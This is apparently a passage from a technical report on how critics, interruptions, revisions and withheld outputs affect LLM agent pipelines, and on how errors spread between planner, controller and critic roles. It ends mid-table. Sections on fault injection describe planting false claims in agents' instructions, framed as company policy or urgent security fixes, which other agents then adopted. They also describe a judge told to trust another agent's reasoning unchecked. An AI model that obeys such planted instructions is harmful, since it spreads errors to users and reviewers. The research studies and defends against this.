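The harm a false rejection does depends on how the system acts on it. Suppose the critic objects to the lamp run. If the run is still going, the system can interrupt it and make the controller reconsider. If the run has finished, the system can ask for a revised result or withhold the result from the customer. Interrupting and revising can repair bad work but can also spoil good work. Withholding keeps the result from the customer without changing the work.

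### Interrupting a run

To measure the effect of interruptions, researchers run the same tasks twice, once with the agent alone and once with a critic that can interrupt it. A recovery is a task that fails without the critic and succeeds with it. A disruption is the reverse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use three rates:

- *p* is the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own.
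- *r*, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic.
- *d*, the disruption rate, is the share of the agent's own successes that become failures with the critic.

Recoveries make up *p* × *r* of all tasks, and disruptions make up (1 − *p*) × *d*. Every other task ends the same way both times, so:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

The change is zero when *p* = *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*). Interruptions help only if the agent fails more often than that.

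Vasudev and colleagues tested this in a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, the household game, using the small model Qwen-3-8B as the agent. The agent alone failed about 89% of the tasks. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, which puts the threshold at 0.56 ÷ 0.68, or about 82%. Since 89% is above the threshold, the critic should help, by 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or 4.7 percentage points. The expected gain is positive even though the critic broke successes at more than four times the rate at which it rescued failures, because the agent had so few successes to break.

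The pilot also showed a gain of 4.7 points, but this doesn't test the formula, which is calculated from the same runs. A more useful test is whether a pilot predicts results on a larger set of tasks. On 202 ALFWorld tasks, the critic raised Qwen-3-8B's success from 5.8% to between 6.9% and 8.6%, depending on how it intervened, so the pilot got the direction right but overestimated the gain. The pilot's threshold was also uncertain. The percentages imply about 16 successful runs, of which interruptions broke 9, so the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. That range alone moves the threshold between 74% and 86%.

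### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The critic in these experiments was a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained to predict from a partial run whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen example from a failed run a higher risk score than one from a successful run 94% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

When the critic's risk estimate passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run. Vasudev and colleagues tested both kinds of interruption, with and without a statistical correction to the critic's probabilities. The table gives success rates in percent, with the range across these four versions.

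| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| GAIA (research tasks with tools) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
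| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

Even the best version of the critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score on HotPotQA by about 26 points. The same critic made little difference to GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and helped slightly on ALFWorld, where all three agents usually fail. But a high failure rate doesn't guarantee that the critic will help. Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of the GAIA tasks and still did worse with it, so a pilot on one kind of task can't be used to set the threshold for another.

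The harm came from interruptions early in the run. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B correctly answered "Gweilo" at once. After three interruptions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters, and the test scored it as wrong. On another question, the agent also had the right answer immediately, but the interruptions made it search until it ran out of steps. This problem was worst for MiniMax-M2.1, whose share of unanswered HotPotQA questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

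A critic can lower the success rate only by interrupting runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and a perfect predictor of failure would never interrupt those. Vasudev and colleagues therefore seem only half right to conclude that the main problem is how agents react to interruption and that better prediction would help little. By their own estimate, interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points. That is a small gain, but for MiniMax-M2.1 it would have replaced a loss of 26 points with a gain of 4.

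The AUROC doesn't reflect these false alarms because it depends only on how the critic ranks runs. A critic can rank every failing run above every successful one and still give all of them a risk above 60%. In one batch of 100 HotPotQA questions, the system interrupted Qwen-3-8B at least three times on 78 of them. The agent alone answered 58 correctly, so at least 36 of those 58 must have been among the interrupted questions. Interrupting equally often but at random worked about as well, with 49% success against 51% with the critic. Other risk thresholds between 40% and 90% also left success below the agent's unaided level.

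Some of the flips are due to chance. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that at least one of two runs by Qwen-3-8B would be correct on 68% of HotPotQA questions, compared with 57% for a single run. By that figure, about 11 questions in 100 would go from wrong to right on a second attempt without a critic, and about 11 would go from right to wrong. The batch of 100 had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. A pilot should therefore also rerun the agent without the critic to measure how many outcomes change by chance.

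The experiment used one small critic, three agents and warnings that didn't explain what was wrong. A 14-billion-parameter critic predicted failure no better, probably because it was trained on the same narrow data. The best ALFWorld gain, 2.8 points, is below the 4 points that the test could reliably detect. The paper's pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions also don't fit its success rates, since they imply clear gains for Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7 on benchmarks where neither gained. The collapse of MiniMax-M2.1 is far too large for any of these problems to explain.

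### Choosing when to step in

A critic could do better by predicting whether an interruption would help rather than whether the run will fail. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), a different team from ConPAct's, measured this directly in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, in simulated apps, household tasks and an online store. They then went back to each step except the last, inserted a message of advice and let the agent finish from there. The advice came from the agent's own reflection, a critic that inspected the environment, a stronger model, or an adviser with notes on how the agent had failed before. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

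Advice often did harm. In the simulated apps, giving advice at a random step of a successful run lowered the success rate by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 points for Qwen.

Li and colleagues calculated 14 measures of the model's uncertainty at each step, and the measures that best detected failing runs were not the best at identifying the steps where advice helped. In runs that advice could rescue, the first error usually came in the last third, while advice helped most around the middle, so a critic that correctly identifies the faulty step may still give its advice too late.

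The team's own monitor, VoS, learns from the recorded endings to estimate how much advice at each step would change the final score. It intervenes only if the estimate passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that VoS intervenes in no more than a chosen share of successful training runs, between 5% and 30%. This limits the disruption rate, *d*. If advice breaks 32% of the successful runs it touches, *d* is 32% when every run gets advice, but 3.2% when only one successful run in ten does.

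VoS, Li and colleagues' monitor, raised the average score in all 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and mode of use, with a mean gain of 7.8 points. In the simulated apps, interrupting every run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points, while VoS raised it by about 1. On ALFWorld, VoS raised Gemma's success rate from 74.5% to 82.6% when it intervened during the run. Gemma fails only about a quarter of these tasks by itself, so VoS must have turned at least 32% of those failures into successes. Interruptions can evidently help an agent that usually succeeds, provided the advice is specific and given sparingly.

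The training data takes a lot of work to collect, because the researchers had to rerun each agent from every step with every kind of advice. A new agent or type of task needs new data. The reruns also require an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is possible in a simulated shop but not in a real one, where a conversation with a customer can't be undone.

### Asking for a revision

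A revision happens after the agent has produced an answer. Suppose a share *a* of its answers is correct. Let *k* be the chance that a correct answer stays correct after revision, and *c* the chance that revision fixes a wrong one. The accuracy after one round is then:

new accuracy = *k* × *a* + *c* × (1 − *a*)

Accuracy stops changing when the new value equals the old one. Setting *a* = *ka* + *c* − *ca* and solving for *a* gives the limit:

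*a* = *c* ÷ (1 − *k* + *c*)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and show that each round multiplies the distance to it by *k* − *c*. If *k* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.3, the limit is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%, and each round closes 40% of the remaining gap.

| Rounds of revision | Agent that starts at 60% | Agent that starts at 85% |
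|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 81.0% |
| 2 | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 77.2% |

Both agents approach 75%, so revision improves the weaker one and makes the stronger one worse. The condition is the same as for interruptions, with *c* as the recovery rate and 1 − *k* as the disruption rate. If revision never damaged a correct answer, *k* would be 1 and accuracy would approach 100%.

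The model assumes that *k* and *c* stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues checked this on eight LLMs and eight benchmarks by asking each question again for five rounds, and the predicted curves fit the measured ones well. The LLMs were from the GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 generation, and none of the tests involved an outside critic. Over more rounds, *c* will probably fall because the easy mistakes get fixed first.

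A critic changes both *k* and *c* by choosing which answers get revised. Suppose a revision spoils 30% of the correct answers it touches and fixes 40% of the wrong ones. If the system revises everything, *k* is 0.7, *c* is 0.4, and a round of revision helps only agents with accuracy below 57%. Now suppose the system revises only the answers a critic rejects, and that this critic, like the retail critic, rejects 17% of correct answers and 61% of incorrect ones. Then *k* is 1 − 0.17 × 0.3, or 0.949, and *c* is 0.61 × 0.4, or 0.244. A round of revision now helps any agent with accuracy below about 83%, because the critic leaves most correct answers alone, even though it also misses many mistakes.

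### How often revisions help and harm

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026), who is not the lead author of the retail study, counted the flips in both directions for 29 open-weight models. Each model answered questions and then revised its answers without any new information. The three tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school maths) and Corr2Cause (whether a correlation supports a causal claim). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

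Two of the models show why the starting accuracy matters so much.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 381 (35.0%) | 122 (35.0%) |
| Correct answers spoiled | 44 (19.1%) | 159 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Limit that these rates imply | 65% | 87% |

The larger model fixed the same share of its wrong answers as the smaller model and spoiled a much smaller share of its correct ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with eight times as many correct answers as wrong ones. The smaller model's gain probably overstates the benefit of revising. Its first-attempt accuracy of 17% is far below what Llama-3.1-8B usually scores on school maths, so the test's format may have lowered that first score.

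The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. When eleven of the models revised the same BoolQ answers under five different instructions, all five instructions lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and stronger pressure to change the answer added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The harness can be the reason that revision changes no results. OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, and no answer flipped. On 432 questions, the model's reply contained no explicit decision, so the harness kept the old answer by default.

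Zhang also trained small classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision of every answer and 86.0% with the classifier. On Corr2Cause, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't prove that every classifier's training and test questions were separate. Even so, they show that a team has to compare selective revision with both revising every answer and revising none.

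### Revisions based on evidence

Revision works better when the critic can find something concrete. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system for competition maths, checks each answer in two directions. The backward check puts the answer into the original problem and tests whether it meets the conditions. The forward check looks through the solution for the first step that doesn't follow. Both use mathematical software for exact calculations. The system accepts an answer only if the same version passes both checks, and any change to the answer cancels the earlier passes.

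Zou and colleagues tested BiVerify on 170 problems with seven model settings, for 1,190 answers in all. It repaired 261 of the wrong answers (40.3%) and damaged 22 of the correct ones (4.1%), which raised accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. Under the revision model, these rates imply an accuracy limit of about 91%. The one setting that started near that limit, at 88.8%, had no net gain. Revision based on the model's own feedback, without the mathematical checks, lowered accuracy in that setting to 83.5%.

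When a check fails, BiVerify can revise the check instead of the answer. This protects correct answers from faulty checks, such as the broken checking programs in VerifierBench. A system that always revises the answer would change correct answers to satisfy those programs. Using both checks repaired 51 more wrong answers than using the forward check alone, and each setup damaged 22 correct answers.

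More rounds still carry some risk. Another 27 wrong answers became correct and then went wrong again before the end. Competition maths also suits this method unusually well because its problems contain conditions that software can test, which customers' requests seldom do.

*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) tests a critic in a setting closer to ordinary tool use. The system, MAKA, answers engineers' questions about machining rotor blades. Its critic can accept a result, send it back with new instructions or, after a set number of attempts, pass it to a person. Six models each answered 75 questions both with and without the critic.

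Adding the critic raised the F1 score for tool choice from 0.29 to 0.67. This score combines the share of called tools that the question required with the share of required tools that the agent called. The critic improved tool choice in 58.7% of the 450 pairs.

But the researchers had deliberately removed some of the hints about which tools to use from 423 of the 450 pairs. The test therefore shows that a critic can repair runs that lack these hints. With so few intact runs, it could hardly show how often the critic makes good ones worse, and Hoang and colleagues don't report how many pairs got worse. F1 measures the choice of tools, so the final answers may have improved by more or less than the F1 score did.

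### Withholding the final output

A system that only withholds output can't spoil good work in this way. In the retail experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the critic judged each run after it had finished, and its verdict led to no revision or retry. The critic rejected 16 of the 92 correct runs and 83 of the 137 incorrect ones, which left 76 correct and 54 incorrect runs. Six of those 54 had not ended normally and so don't count as false acceptances, which leaves 48, compared with 131 without the critic. False acceptances fell from 57.2% to 21.0% of all 229 runs.

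That percentage can make the results customers receive look better than they are. The store would have released about 124 results, 76 correct and 48 incorrect, so about 39% of them would still have been wrong, compared with about 59% without the critic. In a smaller airline test, the critic again caught 61% of incorrect runs, but it also withheld 7 of 17 correct ones.

Whether this is worth the cost depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Zhang and colleagues compare a system that has an added component with the same system without it:

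net value per run = *V* × (increase in success rate) + *L* × (reduction in false acceptances) − (added cost)

*V* is the value of a successful run, and *L* is the loss from a false acceptance. Both are amounts of money that the operator has to choose, and the two changes are shares of all runs. Setting the net value to zero gives the break-even loss, the smallest *L* at which the component pays for itself:

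break-even *L* = (added cost − *V* × increase in success rate) ÷ (reduction in false acceptances)

On tasks that change the store's records, the critic reduced false acceptances by 48.4 percentage points and added $0.0079 to the cost of each run. It acts after the work is done, so it can't change the success rate. It therefore breaks even if each false acceptance it prevents would have cost the store $0.0079 ÷ 0.484, or about 1.6 cents, which is low enough that almost any shop would install it.

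However, the formula omits the cost of withholding correct work, which Zhang and colleagues say a real deployment would have to count. Let *W* be the cost of withholding one correct result, such as the price of having an employee review it. Across the 229 runs, the critic stopped 83 incorrect results and withheld 16 correct ones. Ignoring its tiny running cost, the critic pays for itself if 83 × *L* is greater than 16 × *W*, so a false acceptance has to cost at least about a fifth as much as a withheld correct result. If a review costs $10, *L* must be at least about $2, a hundred times the original break-even figure.

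With a better agent that was right 90% of the time, most of the same critic's rejections would be mistaken. Acting on them would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong result did more than two and a half times as much harm as withholding a correct one. That is still realistic for a large refund to the wrong person, but probably not for a wrong answer about opening hours.

### A better plan or a critic at the end

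In a separate experiment, the same study tested whether money is better spent on planning. The agent received either a plan that someone had written for the specific task or the same number of words shuffled from the store's policy, so that any difference would come from the plan's content rather than the extra text. Over 265 matched pairs of runs, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2 to 13.4. The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones.

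These plans may be better than anything a planner could write. A person prepared them in advance, and the study has no record of what that person knew about the tasks. If they had seen the correct solutions, the plans may have revealed part of the answer. Plans the models wrote themselves clearly helped one model but helped the others little or not at all.

A plan can make more runs succeed, whereas a critic at the end can only block bad results. Which is worth more depends on *L*. Zhang and colleagues calculated both values on tasks that change records, averaging over assumed values of $1, $5 and $20 per success. The figures for the critic exclude a small difference in success rates that its verdicts can't have caused.

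| Loss from a false acceptance | Value of the written plan per run | Value of the critic per run |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.97 | $0.96 |
| $200 | $35.13 | $96.75 |

On these figures, the critic becomes a better choice than the plan once a false acceptance costs more than about $5. Combining planning, repair, memory, tool rules and the critic reduced false acceptances by only 1.4 points more than the critic alone. The combination added twelve times as much cost as the critic, and its success rate was lower than with no additions.

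### Why a withheld refund is still a refund

The value formula counts a rejected run as a loss avoided, which is correct only if the loss would come from the agent's message to the customer. For example, withholding a false message that an issue is settled prevents harm if the customer would have stopped checking after reading it. But if the agent has already refunded the wrong order, rejecting the run doesn't recover the money. Withholding the message may even delay discovery of the mistake, because the customer who could have spotted it doesn't see the message. The value of rejecting a run after a state-changing action therefore depends on whether someone acts on the rejection.

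The obvious response to a rejection is to try again, which the retail experiment didn't test. In the revision model, a new answer replaces the old one. That holds for a maths problem, but a second refund is added to the first. If the critic rejects a correct refund and the system starts over, the customer may receive the money twice.

In the lamp run, the exchange has already gone through when the critic rejects it, and the store allows only one exchange per order. A second attempt would probably fail, and the controller may then tell the customer that the exchange is impossible even though the white lamp is on its way. To avoid this, the system has to check what the first attempt changed before retrying.

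## How an error in one role spreads to the others

Multiplying per-step success rates, a common argument against long agent runs, often overestimates how many of them fail. With 95% reliability per step, the calculation gives ten steps a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of all succeeding, and twenty steps about 36%. It assumes that errors are independent, that the run needs every step, and that nothing repairs a failed step, but real runs often break these assumptions.

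### Testing the multiplication argument

Multiplying a 95% success rate across ten steps gives a 60% chance that the whole run succeeds. This is correct if 95% is the chance that a step succeeds when every earlier step was correct. It holds even if errors spread, because a run without mistakes has none to pass on. But if 95% is an average over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong, multiplying gives the wrong answer when the steps don't fail independently. For example, if a wrong label ruins all ten steps in 5% of runs and nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole run. For the same average success rate per step, spreading concentrates the errors in fewer runs but does more damage in each.

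Some steps can fail without harm. If the controller in the lamp run forgets the closing message, the white lamp still arrives. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) gives an example from a Minecraft crafting test. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns. A team with a coordinator split the task among three agents, one for the recipe, one for the inventory and one for the crafting, but only the crafting was necessary. A mistake about the inventory need not have mattered, since every agent could see the inventory. The messages for the extra steps still used up the team's token budget. On this benchmark, teams with a coordinator succeeded in 28.2% of tasks, compared with 56.8% for single agents.

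Repair probably makes the most difference. *MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot with a planner, a controller built from reusable skills such as "pick up", and a critic that checks camera images as the robot works. In one simulated task, the robot has to put three soda cans in the kitchen bin, which takes twelve steps. The robot never failed to move from place to place, but picking things up worked 88.6% of the time and placing them in a container 75%. Multiplying these rates for three cans gives a predicted success rate of (0.886 × 0.75)³, or 29%.

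The robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials. Ten trials is a small sample, and the skill rates are averages over several tasks, but a robot with a true success rate of 29% would do at least this well only about 4% of the time. Across all four simulated tasks, 39% of successful runs needed at least one new plan, for example to fetch a can the robot had dropped.

The system can repair an error only if some part of it detects the error. A wrong label can make a faulty result look correct, so it may be harder to notice than a can on the floor.

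### A wrong label and its critic

If the planner labels the lamp request a return, a critic that checks the result against that label will accept the refund.

If the controller has read the customer's message, it may depart from the plan and make the exchange. This critic checks for a refund, finds none and rejects the only action in the run that served the customer. If the rejection goes back to the planner, the label is still "return", so the next plan includes a refund for a lamp the shop has already exchanged.

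A critic that reads the customer's own words would reverse both verdicts. To estimate the effect, assume the planner chooses the wrong label in 10% of runs and the controller follows the plan in 85%. Like the retail critic described earlier, the critic accepts 83% of what it takes to be correct and 39% of what it takes to be wrong. Assume also that departing from a correct plan ruins the run, and that departing from a wrong one produces the right exchange. The last assumption favors controllers, but it affects only 1.5% of runs.

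| What happens | Share of runs | Released by a critic that reads the label | Released by a critic that reads the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, controller follows the plan | 76.5% | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Right label, controller departs from it | 13.5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong label, controller follows the plan | 8.5% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| Wrong label, controller makes the right exchange | 1.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

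The shop releases an unwanted refund as finished work in 7.1% of all runs if the critic reads the label, and in 3.3% if it reads the request. About 16% of everything released is wrong in the first case, and about 12% in the second.

A 10% rate of wrong labels is probably high for clearly worded requests, since the strongest planners in *Agent Planning Benchmark* misread the goal in roughly 0.3% to 4% of cases. A lower rate reduces the figures for wrong labels in proportion. At 4%, unwanted refunds fall to 2.8% of runs with the critic that reads the label and 1.3% with the critic that doesn't, so the first still releases about twice as many.

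When the critic reads the label, improving the controller or the critic leads to more unwanted refunds. A controller that always followed the plan would raise the share of runs that release one from 7.1% to 8.3%. If the controller still followed the plan 85% of the time, but the critic accepted 95% of what it takes to be correct and only 10% of what it takes to be wrong, the share would be 8.1%, because the critic would more reliably accept refunds that match a wrong label. A critic with the same acceptance rates that reads the request would release unwanted refunds in 0.9% of runs.

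Errors can also spread from the critic back to the planner. If the critic rejects a correct exchange because it has no access to the order record, the planner may treat "exchange" as the wrong label and change it. A system that stores rejections as lessons for later attempts, as a proof-search system might, could carry the mistake into many later runs.

### Planting faults in a chain

The calculation above uses assumed rates. Researchers measure how errors spread by planting faults in a system, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

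Besides the routing test described earlier, Chen and colleagues used OrchestraBench to inject faults into a chain of arithmetic in which each stage needs the previous stage's result. They simulated five faults by altering prompts, with 30 runs of each. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked through every stage, so the experiment had no separate planner, controller or critic. The researchers then repeated the same calculations as a loan application that passes through four roles, from intake officer to approval manager.

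| Planted fault | Arithmetic: runs with a correct final answer | Arithmetic: later stages corrupted | Loan: runs with a correct final answer | Loan: later stages corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | 100% | 0 | 70% | 0.6 |
| Ambiguous delegation (unclear instruction) | 30% | 1.4 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Polluted context | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Conflicting outputs | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Premature action | 0% | 2 | 0% | 2 |

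The tool fault did no harm in the arithmetic version because the model did the sum without the tool, but a shop's controller can't exchange a lamp without the exchange function. A failed tool usually returns an error, though, so the model at least has a sign that something is wrong.

The bottom three faults are hidden, meaning the run continues normally with a wrong value. Sonnet never recovered from them. When the arithmetic test was repeated with Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, the only recoveries were by Opus, in 10% of runs with conflicting outputs. Retrying only delayed detection, because the fault was still in the input and the model reproduced it. In the shop, a controller that retries a plan for a return will likewise attempt another return.

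In a further 750 runs, Chen and colleagues planted the error near the start of chains of different lengths. Excluding the tool fault, which never spread, the average number of corrupted later stages rose from 0.93 in a three-stage chain to 4.67 in a seven-stage chain. Most of this increase follows from the chain's design, because each stage uses the previous result and an uncorrected wrong value therefore corrupts every later stage. The three hidden faults did this at every length, corrupting the only later stage in the shortest chain and all five in the longest. The design also explains the zeros in the table, since a corrupted value that persists always makes the final answer wrong.

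Ambiguous delegation is more informative because its outcome wasn't fixed in advance.

| Stages in the chain | Later stages that could be corrupted | Average corrupted by ambiguous delegation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 70% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.2 | 73% |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 7 | 5 | 3.7 | 74% |

The share stays at about 70% as the chain gets longer, but it would fall if later stages often caught the mistake. This suggests that the model either worked out the unclear instruction at once or carried the error to the end.

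One version of the system seemed to contain errors much better. It gave the model the correct value from the stage before the fault and permission to fix anything that looked wrong, and the model recovered in 67% of runs with the four faults other than the tool fault. When Chen and colleagues withheld only the correct value, recovery fell to 8%, about the same as with no special policy. Like the actor in the ConPAct puzzle experiments, the model could use a trusted value to repair the chain but rarely detected the problem without one. In the lamp run, the trusted value is the customer's original message, and every role that doesn't receive it has to rely on the planner's label.

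### Sequences and loops

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 kinds of fault in complete multi-agent systems, using GPT-5 and the weaker DeepSeek-V3. The systems included MetaGPT, which writes software in a fixed sequence of roles, and Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send a bad answer back for repair. The score is the share of normally completed tasks that a system still completes with the fault present.

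| Planted fault | MetaGPT (sequence) | Table-Critic (loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that can't be carried out | 44% with DeepSeek-V3, 56% with GPT-5 | over 89% |
| Conflicting role descriptions | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
| Contradictory or vague user request | at most 14% | 17% to 41% |
| Instruction to trust another agent's output | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

The two systems perform different tasks, so the whole difference between the columns can't be attributed to the loop. The comparison within Table-Critic is more useful. Its loop repaired most bad plans but far fewer bad requests, because the judge received the same damaged request as the other agents. Some of those tasks were also unrecoverable, since no agent can reconstruct a sorting order that the researchers replaced with "organize the data appropriately".

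The bottom row gives the closest experimental evidence on a critic that adopts another role's mistake. The researchers instructed Table-Critic's judge to accept the answering agent's reasoning without checking it, then put errors into that reasoning. GPT-5 followed the instruction and let the errors through. DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, did much better because it often checked anyway.

Few engineers would deliberately write such an instruction, but a critic that must judge whether "the return" succeeded similarly has to accept the label. A model that follows its prompt more closely will be less likely to check whether the customer wanted a return. DeepSeek's failure to follow the instruction isn't a sensible safeguard, because it would be equally unwelcome when the instruction was right.

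Access to earlier messages can also limit the spread. In a test that removed essential information on its way between agents, MetaGPT still completed over 90% of its usual tasks because later agents could find the missing details in a shared message pool. Camel, in which two agents pass information back and forth, completed about 67%. MetaGPT runs its agents in sequence, so a loop like Camel's is not always safer.

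Whenever the systems responded to a tool fault (a wrong tool, a wrong value or a malformed call), they fixed it, but in the worst case only about 61% of those runs finished the task.

### Where the error starts

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked how a single false claim spread through teams of three or four agents. They put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's standing instructions and counted how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of six popular frameworks, every agent did. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. The reviewers on these teams also adopted the claim.

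In two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached the whole team, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of the team in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. In the lamp pipeline, the planner is in the coordinator's position, because both the controller and the critic may work from the planner's label.

How easily a false claim spreads depends partly on how it is presented. When Xie and colleagues inserted one as a plain message, it rarely affected the final output, except in one case where it did so in 46.7% of runs. The same kind of claim presented as company policy or an urgent security fix succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. An objective label probably spreads more like the policy and security claims, since other roles receive it as an instruction.

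The researchers also give a formula for the spread. Let *s* be the chance that an agent holds the error now, and *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on the chances for the agents whose messages it reads. In the next round, its chance is:

*s*(next) = (1 − δ) × *s* + (1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − β*s*₁)(1 − β*s*₂)…]

Here β is the chance that the error passes along one connection in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The first term covers agents that keep the error, and the second covers those that pick it up from at least one neighbour. Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign for small initial errors, which tend to grow if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its connections feed back into one another.

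For five agents that all read each other's messages, ρ is 4. The fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so β × ρ is 1.48, about 60 times δ. But comparing β × ρ with δ fails as a warning sign for a one-way chain, the simplest form of planner, controller and critic. Such a chain has no feedback, so ρ is 0 and the comparison predicts no growth. In the experiment, the error still reached 92% of the agents in a five-agent chain. The full formula matched that result well, so it is the one to use for a one-way pipeline. These fits come from tests in which agents passed along a meaningless codeword, so they are better evidence of how text spreads than of how agents come to believe a mistake.

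Xie and colleagues argue that correcting an error late is worse than correcting it early. On average, a correction in round 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one in round 6 came after 3.9. Because this measure counts contaminated work before the correction, it almost certainly rises with delay and can't show that the later correction was harder to make. In the shop, the stronger reason to correct an error early is that step 5 changes the order.

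Detecting an error did little to keep it out of the final output unless the system also blocked it. The study's own defence checks individual claims and blocks false ones before they reach the next agent. With the checks but no blocking, the final output stayed free of the error in 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The full defence raised this to an average of 89% to 94%, depending on how many claims it checked.

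### The 17-fold figure

Kim and colleagues report a much larger figure in their scaling study, where independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Independent agents never communicate, and the system joins their outputs. Centralized teams report to a coordinator, decentralized teams debate, and hybrid teams do both. The last column below is calculated from the average success rates.

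| Structure | Reported error amplification | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

A single agent already failed 53.4% of the time, so no team could fail even twice as often, and the 17.2 can't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general limit. If *n* workers err independently and one surviving error ruins the result, the team fails at most *n* times as often as one worker, which is far below 17 times for the small teams in the main comparison.

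The reported factor instead estimates, from the text of the traces, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Kim and colleagues put the amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3 for failed tasks. In their statistical model, the larger factor had no significant effect on success by itself once they accounted for the other measures (p = 0.658).

The coordinator caught mistakes. Contradictory reasoning appeared in 9.1% of centralized cases, compared with 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents, and omitted context appeared in 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2%. Average success still didn't improve, because centralized teams needed nearly four times as many turns within the same token budget. Results also varied widely by task. Compared with single agents, centralized teams had an 81% higher success rate on financial analysis but half the success rate on the crafting test.

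These findings are consistent with those of Xie and colleagues. A coordinator can stop a worker's error before it reaches the other agents, but the coordinator's own errors go directly to all of them. A planner that also acts as critic has the same weakness, because no other agent checks its label.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of LLM agents were more reliable than groups of traditional agents in several network structures. It tested them using ideas from Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of systems that must agree even though some members send false messages. The traditional agents were simpler software, so the result does not rule out errors spreading widely among LLM agents.

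### When the critic stops the error

Tests of the household robot provide the clearest evidence that a critic can stop errors from spreading. Liu and colleagues removed parts of MobiAgent and ran each version ten times on each of the four simulated tasks.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 65% |
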